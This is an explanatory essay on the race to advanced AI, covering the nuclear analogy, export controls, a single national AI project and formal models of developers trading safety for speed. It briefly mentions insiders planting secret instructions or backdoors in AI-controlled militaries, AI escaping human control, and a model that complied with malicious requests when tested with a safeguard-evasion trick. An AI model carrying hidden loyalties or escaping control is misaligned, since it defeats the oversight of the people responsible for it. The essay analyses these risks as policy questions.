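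The American nuclear monopoly did not last, and it did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) acknowledges that the bomb gave America unparalleled international influence, but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

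People disagree about why the United States did not do more with its nuclear monopoly. Its early bombs may have been too few and too weak, with yields of only about 20 kilotons. A participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests instead that killing millions of people without being able to claim self-defense would have been politically unacceptable. Some people did advocate a preventive war, but the opportunity soon passed. The participant estimates that the Soviet Union had 300–400 warheads by 1953, though other estimates are lower.

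If the United States was unable to win outright, a country with advanced AI would need an even greater advantage to do so. If the United States was able but unwilling, then an advantage is decisive only for a government prepared to use it. A democracy that won the AI race but refused to attack or cripple its rivals might see them catch up, as the Soviet Union did, while a more ruthless government might stop them. The history is therefore a better reason to keep a ruthless government from getting far ahead than to expect that winning would keep one's own country safe.

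AI differs from the bomb in ways that help both sides of the argument. It is a general-purpose technology, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes, so a leader could gain in many fields at once. Unlike the bomb, AI can also help to design better versions of itself. If it could disarm a rival without killing anyone, even a decent government might be willing to use it. On the other hand, a follower six months behind already has powerful AI, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945.

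Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on weapons, and he regards American leadership as the only method that has been shown to work. But the Soviet Union, which had had nuclear weapons since 1949, helped negotiate the main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Agreement between rivals explains that treaty at least as well as enforcement by a single leader does.

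### How much is winning worth?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about a decisive advantage affect the case for racing. Two countries each choose whether to race. Higher numbers stand for better outcomes, and only their order matters. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as a supporter of racing might see them and then as the two authors revise them.

| Your country's choice | Rival does not race | Rival races |
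|---|---|---|
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |
| Do not race | 3 | 0 |

With the original numbers, your country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The authors lower the payoff when both race because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. For example, a stronger AI might dominate today's systems but not a rival only slightly behind. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not.

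But in their revised table, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Lowering the value of winning is therefore not enough to make holding back the better choice. They could have lowered the payoff for racing alone further, because a country that does so also runs a greater risk of building misaligned AI. If that risk reduced the payoff to 2, the country would do better to hold back whenever its rival did.

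If the rival is certain to race, restraint still looks like the worse choice in the table unless a reckless race is worse than the rival's victory. The authors accept that it could be, since human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. They put more weight on the reply that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

They also confine their argument to races for a decisive advantage. Without one, they say, a race has no clear finish and the losers can catch up. Anthropic agrees that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. This framing makes its position easier to defend but less urgent. If the contest never ends, falling behind for a year is harmful but not final. Anthropic's warning that the opportunity may soon close is much stronger if the winner can do something irreversible.

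### Would an authoritarian winner be worse?

Permanent dictatorship is the clearest example of an irreversible outcome. Even the harshest rulers have needed soldiers, police and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this dependence on human enforcers. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Aschenbrenner imagined an end point with robotic police who always obey, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection. A dictator with these tools would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt.

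Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he wants to keep a system in which people can discover and correct their mistakes. His case for democracy therefore does not depend on Americans having better values. The need to correct mistakes is a good reason to fear lock-in by anyone, especially by a government that already suppresses dissent. He also says he does not know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence.

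*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds Amodei's concern about China strange, because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. It is hard to see how American victory would protect them. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to use AI against its own citizens, so China could become a permanent surveillance state even if it came second. Who leads matters much more for China's ability to dominate other countries. Its ability to export repression depends partly on price, since other autocrats may be content with cheap models that are good enough.

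Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from such governments, which might limit repression at home as well as conquest abroad. The effect on repression would depend on how much computing power repression needs. Existing systems in Xinjiang suggest that governments can carry out a great deal of repression with technology far short of transformative AI.

Who wins might also affect safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is strong evidence that the model was easier to misuse, but we can infer little from it about whether the model's goals were misaligned.

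In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei goes further and says Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones and more willing to disclose their failures. But the incidents make it difficult to treat an American lead as a substitute for caution.

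### Could someone seize power at home?

AI that frees a dictator from relying on human enforcers could do the same for an elected leader. Amodei imagines a government using an automated drone army to carry out unlawful orders that professional soldiers might refuse. He also worries about AI that infers the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available data.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people could take over an AI-controlled military without holding office. Insiders might plant secret instructions during development, the developer's employees might exploit a backdoor, or a foreign enemy might seize the system by cyberattack. People already in power could use the same system for a "self-coup", taking powers the law does not give them.

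The competition argument is incomplete if it rests only on a comparison of countries as they are today. Suppose, for illustration, that an authoritarian winner had a 70% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship and a democratic winner had a 10% chance. A democratic win would then lower the risk by 60 percentage points. If the democratic winner's chance were 40%, its win would lower the risk by only 30 points, though the democracy would still be the better winner.

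Amodei proposes ways to keep that chance low. Courts or a legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons, and governments would not be allowed to use fully autonomous weapons at home. The law would stop agencies from buying bulk personal data they could not otherwise collect. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI at least as good as the government's. These measures would help even if no country gained a lasting lead. But they take time to pass and test, so a government that rushes could win before it has the checks that would make its victory safe.

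Nobody can be very confident about which winner would be better. It seems reasonable to prefer a country with elections, independent courts and a free press to one without them, and that preference could justify serious effort to help it win if whoever leads in AI will end up ruling. But it is much harder to know who will govern that country when transformative AI arrives, or which officials and executives will control the system. People may also be too quick to see themselves as the good side.

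### Which company should lead?

The competition argument also applies to companies. If someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it may be better for the most responsible developer to be at the front. Amodei says that declining to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", has been to build carefully and succeed commercially so that other companies compete on safety.

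For this strategy to work, the company needs enough customers and influence that its rivals copy its safety practices and not just its speed, but it does not need a decisive advantage. It also has to remain careful while trying to stay at the front. Amodei's call for a slowdown is evidence that the strategy has not been enough.

Every company can tell itself that it must build powerful AI before a less responsible rival does, and the rival can think the same about it. A developer that accepts a real loss of speed, money or secrecy to make everyone safer gives outsiders better evidence of its responsibility than one that merely promises to use its lead well. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whether or not its competitors do the same.

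Even a responsible company might become too powerful. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission, and he thinks the industry should look for stronger arrangements. If he is right, which company leads matters less than whether anyone else can stop it.

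### Would the winner control its AI?

These arguments assume that the winner's AI does what the winner wants. Bauschard thinks Amodei is inconsistent about this, because he writes that AI may escape human control and transform society when the subject is safety, but treats it as an obedient tool of ordinary nation-states when the subject is China. Amodei can consistently fear both outcomes without knowing which will happen. But the more likely it is that nobody will control the AI, the smaller the expected benefit of a democratic lead.

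Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead is most likely to become decisive if AI improves itself very rapidly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. Such rapid improvement would make winning more valuable, but it would also make it less certain that humans would be the winners.

Advocates of competition reply that a lead can improve safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years rather than two months, so that the United States could pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to check its work. Anthropic likewise fears that companies that are nearly level would rush out their products and that governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

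The reply is reasonable, but if the leader uses six months of a 12-month lead for safety, it has only six left for military or political advantage. Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of mere months might be decisive, so a government that believed him would find it very hard to give up six months.

In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) tried to separate commercial and military competition with China from the race to superintelligence. He wanted the United States to out-compete China in the former, but thought the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and was open to a verified deal with China. This would limit competition to technologies people can control, which might not include superintelligence. But ordinary commercial and military competition also pays for the chips, talent and data centers that a race to superintelligence would use.

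## What does each frame recommend, and where do the recommendations conflict?

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay lists actions that each frame might recommend. People focused on caution might try to improve trust between the major powers, for instance through an AI version of Pugwash, a conference that aims to reduce the risk of war. They might also oppose hawkish foreign policy, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and urge developers to think hard before publishing research or scaling it up. People focused on competition might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries and help companies with wise leaders move faster.

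Some of these actions work against each other. For example, funding that helps a favored company move faster also adds to investment in AI. Others depend on facts outside both frames, such as how a rival would respond. The table gives each frame's usual advice on five decisions, though many people in each camp would make exceptions.

| Decision | Caution frame | Competition frame | Main disagreement |
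|---|---|---|---|
| Founding or speeding up a responsible developer | Avoid adding to the race | Help it reach the front | Does its good example outweigh the speed it adds? |
| Export controls on AI chips | Opinions differ | Tighten them | Is a longer lead worth the hostility? |
| Publishing research and model weights | Share safety findings, hold back advances in capability | Keep secrets from rivals, unless openness wins users | Who gains most from openness? |
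| A single national project | Oppose one built for racing | Support one that would lengthen the lead | Would rivals respond in kind? |
| Foreign policy | Build trust | Press the advantage | Does pressure make agreement more likely or less? |

### Founding a responsible developer

The argument for putting the most responsible developer in front also supports founding a new lab to fill that role. The worry in the caution frame is that another strong developer gives all the others a reason to hurry. Karnofsky found it very hard to say whether starting a new AI lab would make a good outcome more likely.

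OpenAI tried to guard against this danger in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

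This promise could have replaced competition with cooperation when haste was most dangerous. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily decide that the rival didn't qualify. The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If three companies were within a few months of each other, all three might pass the two-year test, and each could wait for the others to help it.

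Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. Instead, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), expects periods when the company will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing, since it involves governments and allows for a halt, but it does not specify what would trigger such cooperation or oblige OpenAI to give up first place. Altman also acknowledges that OpenAI's influence has grown greatly in recent years. A company that promised to stop competing when it was a small laboratory would have to give up far more to keep that promise once it had grown. Outsiders should therefore put little weight on such promises unless something makes them binding.

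Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the idea was that Anthropic could make the whole industry safer by building AI carefully than by staying out. He stresses that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and tries to make responsible practices an advantage in hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

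Amodei admits "a real tension" here. A company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a founder's account of his own company, and nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic.

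Suppose, in Gan's illustrative model, that a responsible developer makes every level of capability arrive six months sooner. Safety researchers would have six months less to prepare for each level, and the later hazard would be about two thirds higher. To offset this increase, the developer's example and its own safety research would together have to cut that hazard by about 40%. If the developer sped up the field by only one month, a cut of about 8% would be enough.

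A company that stays slightly behind the front can therefore do good with modest influence on others, while one that sets the pace needs a great deal of influence. Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If he is right, the argument for founding a responsible developer is stronger than the argument for making it the leader.

### Export controls on AI chips

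Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. Export controls are therefore the most natural policy in the competition frame. People focused on caution disagree among themselves about these controls. The controls might give the United States room to slow down later by widening its lead, but they could also make China more hostile and more determined to catch up.

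The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centers that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a license. Officials will judge applications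 case by case, so the rule could be strict or lenient in practice.

The policy on older chips is looser. The US government decided to let selected Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, subject to a 25% duty. The chip is a generation behind Nvidia's best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that officials hoped this would slow China's push to make its own chips without giving up the American lead.

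American chips will probably supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and has about 16 times as much. The second gap is smaller because China gets so much computing power from abroad. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just below the export limits. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites forecasts, made before the new rule, that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%.

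Chinese developers also gain from drafting, or benefiting from the leader's work. Their main method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's, although computing power alone would put them about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as having four times as many chips.

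These figures give a rough estimate of what the new rule could achieve. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Without rented and smuggled chips, China would have about 60% of the forecast computing power. Perfect enforcement would therefore add two or three months to the American lead, while stopping distillation would add about six. Chinese companies would probably replace some of the lost chips, which would reduce the rule's effect. But the effect could be larger if their best models depend on foreign chips more than their ordinary services do, as they may. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a former OpenAI researcher who found that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow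 them to buy.

Enforcement can make a large difference. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits for AI chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Some opponents of controls argue that they only make China build its own chips sooner. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump made the same point about sales in November, although he said he would also accept selling China no chips at all. Huawei has made significant progress since the first controls in 2022, but only about 16% of its AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory, so China is still far from self-sufficient. China's government told companies to hold off on buying H200s to protect its own chip industry. It evidently wants independence whether or not the United States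 sells, which weakens the case for selling.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says critics should ask where China would be without the controls. He argues that China already has talent and energy, so with plenty of chips it would be much closer to the United States. This is a better test than whether Chinese models have improved, since the controls could slow their progress without stopping it.

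Chip controls probably do little to slow AI worldwide, though. Chips are so scarce that Amazon says it will not be able to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so chips that don't go to China go to other buyers, mostly American ones. The controls therefore slow China but may speed up the United States, which is a problem for anyone who supports them out of caution. These supporters have to argue that a clear lead would make the United States less hasty. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that his support for controls and his fear of a race "aren't really opposed", because he worries about the United States and China being equally matched.

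A day after the new rule appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. An analyst quoted by The Business Times thinks export controls upset China's leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The rule also came just before the two governments were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. If that dialogue turned into an argument about chips, the controls would have harmed the cooperation that advocates of caution want most.

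### Publishing research and releasing model weights

Both frames give reasons for secrecy. Publishing an advance in capability speeds up every developer and gives rivals for free what the leader paid for. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model.

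The frames differ on whether to share safety research. Someone worried about misaligned AI wants every developer, including those in China, to have the best methods for preventing it. Someone worried about China winning might reply that methods for making AI obey its developers would also help an authoritarian government control its AI. OpenAI mostly took the cautious side in its charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Even people who favor caution may not want complete openness, because in some models of racing, developers take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

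Competition is also a reason to release weights. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, which has made those models popular around the world, including in the United States. This costs the developers revenue, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Singh, Chinese developers now worry that the United States will restrict or ban their open models.

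This limits what an American developer can achieve by keeping its weights secret. If Chinese models are about six months behind and their developers release most of them, the public can download something like today's best American model in roughly half a year. Defenders can do a lot in that time, such as fixing software flaws that the model is good at finding. But if a capability is too dangerous for the public to have at all, one company's secrecy only delays the problem.

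Altman now calls OpenAI's early worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "misplaced". He says the experience led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing AI step by step so that society can adapt to it. The episode shows that developers can overestimate danger, but GPT-2 was extremely weak by today's standards. A developer can correct a mistaken delay the next month, but not a mistaken release.

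Altman also makes a political argument for openness. Euronews reports that he compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. His answer to the competition frame's central question, who benefits, is to try to include everyone. But people can use OpenAI's products without any say over how OpenAI trains, changes or withdraws them. Releasing the model weights would share much more of the power, but it would also be much more dangerous.

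### A single national project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, proposed going much further than export controls. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. According to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the commission's job is to report on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. That job always made it likely to see AI as a contest with China.

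The Manhattan Project comparison caught on, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The nearest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which the government launched that November. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* describes it as a partnership of the Energy Department, 17 national laboratories, companies and universities to build an AI platform for scientific research. It may greatly speed up science, but it does not merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into one developer.

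A real merger might appeal to people in both frames. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that pooling computing power could speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead might let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage. American companies would also no longer race each other. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, since it would have fewer security systems and more help from the government.

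Each of these benefits could disappear. Bureaucracy might slow the project, and the loss of competition might leave it with fewer new ideas. China could merge its own projects, try harder to steal the model, or try to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. If merging made both countries six months faster, the American lead would not grow, and both countries would have six months less for safety research. That would be worse from the caution point of view and no better from the competition one. Politicians who had promoted the project to voters as a way to beat China might also find it very hard to pause.

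Forethought, a research organization, worries most about concentrated power. No other Western developer would have comparable AI or the expertise to expose misconduct by the project. Insiders could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, and the project would be less independent of the government. The public would probably have worse access to advanced AI, because a project without competitors has less need to sell its best models. Laws could require outside access and limit the project's authority, but a powerful project might later ignore them or get them repealed.

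Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she thinks the heads of AI companies have a similarly troubling freedom to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A national project would take those decisions away from company executives, but it might simply give them to the president.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it stresses that the question is very uncertain. It thinks governments could reduce the harm from racing by regulating several companies, and could make each one protect its models. Regulation seems a better first step because a government can merge regulated companies later but would struggle to break up a project that had become extremely powerful. A separate Forethought note tentatively favors an international project instead.

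Concentrated power also weakens the competitive case for a merger, because a slightly higher chance of beating China might not be worth a much higher chance of dictatorship at home.

### Hawkish or cooperative foreign policy

Advocates of caution often want warmer relations with rival countries because neither side will slow down if it expects the other to cheat. Advocates of competition worry that warmer relations would lead the United States to give away chips and knowledge in exchange for promises it could not check. They may also argue that pressure gets a rival to negotiate.

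American policy in late 2026 combined the two approaches. In September, two months before the new chip rule, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They met again on November 19, three days after the rule came out, and promised more cooperation on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had helped write the rule, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI.

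The rule did not end the talks, and it may have given China a reason to continue them. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks China badly needs to prevent further export controls and its best chance of doing so is to stay on good terms with Trump. This fits the hawkish view that pressure can produce cooperation.

But so far the cooperation consists mostly of statements. Trump gave no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. China may also have only postponed its retaliation, since the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts expect China to answer further restrictions in kind, and one of them thinks Trump has less room to keep his promises now that his party has lost both chambers of Congress. Nobody knows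 what China would have agreed to without the chip rule.

American demands are a more basic obstacle. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as helping US companies pursue artificial general intelligence while slowing China down. China has little reason to accept limits on those terms. Amodei's plan would offer China more, because American companies would also slow down, but he wants to keep the export controls. Chinese officials might see that as an offer to freeze the competition while America is ahead. They might still accept if they feared losing control of AI more than coming second.

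### Which actions can both frames support?

Karnofsky thought several actions were valuable despite this uncertainty, including technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, helping governments to have better values and make more thoughtful decisions, and building a community of people who take these issues seriously. Protecting model weights and having outsiders evaluate models may also be valuable.

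Alignment research is the recommendation most likely to appeal to both sides, because people focused on caution want to prevent misaligned AI and those focused on competition need the winner to control what it builds. But alignment research can also speed up AI. One of Karnofsky's examples was training models to summarize text using human feedback. Developers later used similar training to turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought a great deal of money into the field. Successful alignment research would also make racing more attractive, since a country that expects to control its AI has more to gain from being first. These side effects are worth accepting if misalignment is a serious danger, but they favor research that detects bad behavior over research that mainly makes models more useful.

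Protecting model weights keeps rivals from taking a leader's work and keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Forethought adds that it might reduce racing, because a leader whose model is hard to steal has a larger effective lead. But it favors whichever country is ahead, and it is hard to reconcile with releasing weights openly. It would also do little to prevent distillation, which does not require the weights.

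Independent evaluation has gained support quickly. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators, as it promised, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. CoinGeek reports that the government, in a 2026 executive order, also asks companies to let it review new models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier proposal. The length of the review matters to both frames. If developers stopped all work during a review, 90 days would use up about half of a six-month lead, while 30 days would use up a sixth. In practice they can train the next model while they wait, so reviews reduce the leader's advantage much less, but reviews alone will not slow development much either.

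Officials who learn more about AI may become more cautious or more eager to win. The congressional commission took artificial general intelligence seriously two years ago and concluded that the United States should race to build it. Trump decided that AI "may be too super" and announced joint guardrails, but at the same press conference he urged Americans to welcome more data centers. Officials need good information about both the dangers of AI and rival countries, because those who hear about only one will probably favor the strategy it supports.

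In June 2026, Amodei grouped export controls with transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs as policies that keep options open or give the world more insight into what is coming. Transparency and data fit that description well. Export controls may preserve the option of slowing down later, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate with the United States, so they are not a neutral measure.

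Karnofsky's proposal to build a community also leans toward caution. He wants more people who take the caution frame seriously and who seek the best outcome for the whole world rather than for their own country. Many advocates of competition would not fit that description. They should find it easier to accept his proposal to help governments become more thoughtful and inclusive, since a better government would be safer if it won the race and probably more trustworthy as a partner. The difficulty is that governments usually improve slowly, while AI is improving fast.

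## Does racing make AI developers less careful?

Competition leaves developers less time for safety work, but it does not have to make them reckless. A company whose AI caused a catastrophe would lose its own business, so it has a selfish reason to be careful even while racing. People who favor caution think this reason is too weak. Researchers have studied the question mostly with mathematical models of when self-interested rivals would neglect safety.

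### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a simple race that is the starting point for many later models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

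A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore has a reason to cut its safety, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. At that level, the race ends in disaster half the time, and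 both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. An extra team makes each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks. The model has other formulas for teams that know more. Together they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
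|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The last row shows a race in which capability matters more, so that a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Enmity has a large effect, and it is the part of the model closest to the dispute between the two frames. A developer who believes a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe has an e of 1. People who favor competition often encourage that belief. Even if it is correct, it makes developers accept more risk, which everyone else also bears.

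More surprisingly, teams can be less careful when they know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e. A team that is 0.3 ahead, with an e of 1, chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because with more precautions it could lose to a rival that cut corners. Teams that do not know they are close have less reason to reduce their precautions.

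Later work suggests this result is less general. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. It also finds that races are usually at least as dangerous, and sometimes more so, when a small lead gives a larger chance of victory. *Information in risky technology races* suggests that public knowledge of capabilities is probably beneficial, at least early on, but warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

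### When would rivals slow down?

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time.

A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may increase as the firm gets further above the threshold.

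A firm's own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development lowers it at rate β. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. When both pace at speed g, staying exactly at the threshold, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β). Racing therefore raises the growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β).

Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard, λ_eff. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it really is. The firms can keep pacing only if

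λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In other words, the danger has to be at least as large as the extra growth. There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

- **Below 0.5**, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. A firm would gain by racing even if its rival were willing to pace forever.
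- **Between 0.5 and 1**, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects a race. Both would earn more by pacing.
- **Above 1**, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. The danger is so great that a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, mistrust can cause a race that neither firm wants. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader faces a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns about 1.5% less than if it races from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race from the start.

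The cutoffs also show how much danger such a firm would accept. If racing added 10 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, they could sustain pacing only if the effective hazard were at least 10% a year. They would still race at a constant hazard of 5% a year, even though a disaster would then be more likely than not within 14 years. They would accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to other people.

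Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms can grow faster without crossing the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, which was too low to sustain pacing before the change, would then be high enough to rule out permanent racing.

Pacing is also easier if it starts early. When capability is already far above the threshold, safety research would take a long time to catch up, and the firms would rather keep racing than pause for that long. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their example, two equally advanced firms would pause for at most about 0.12 units of time. That discount rate makes the firms very impatient, so the figure is an illustration of the model, not an estimate of how long real companies would wait.

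### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, so their rivals may not know how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up because the first firm is already going at full speed.

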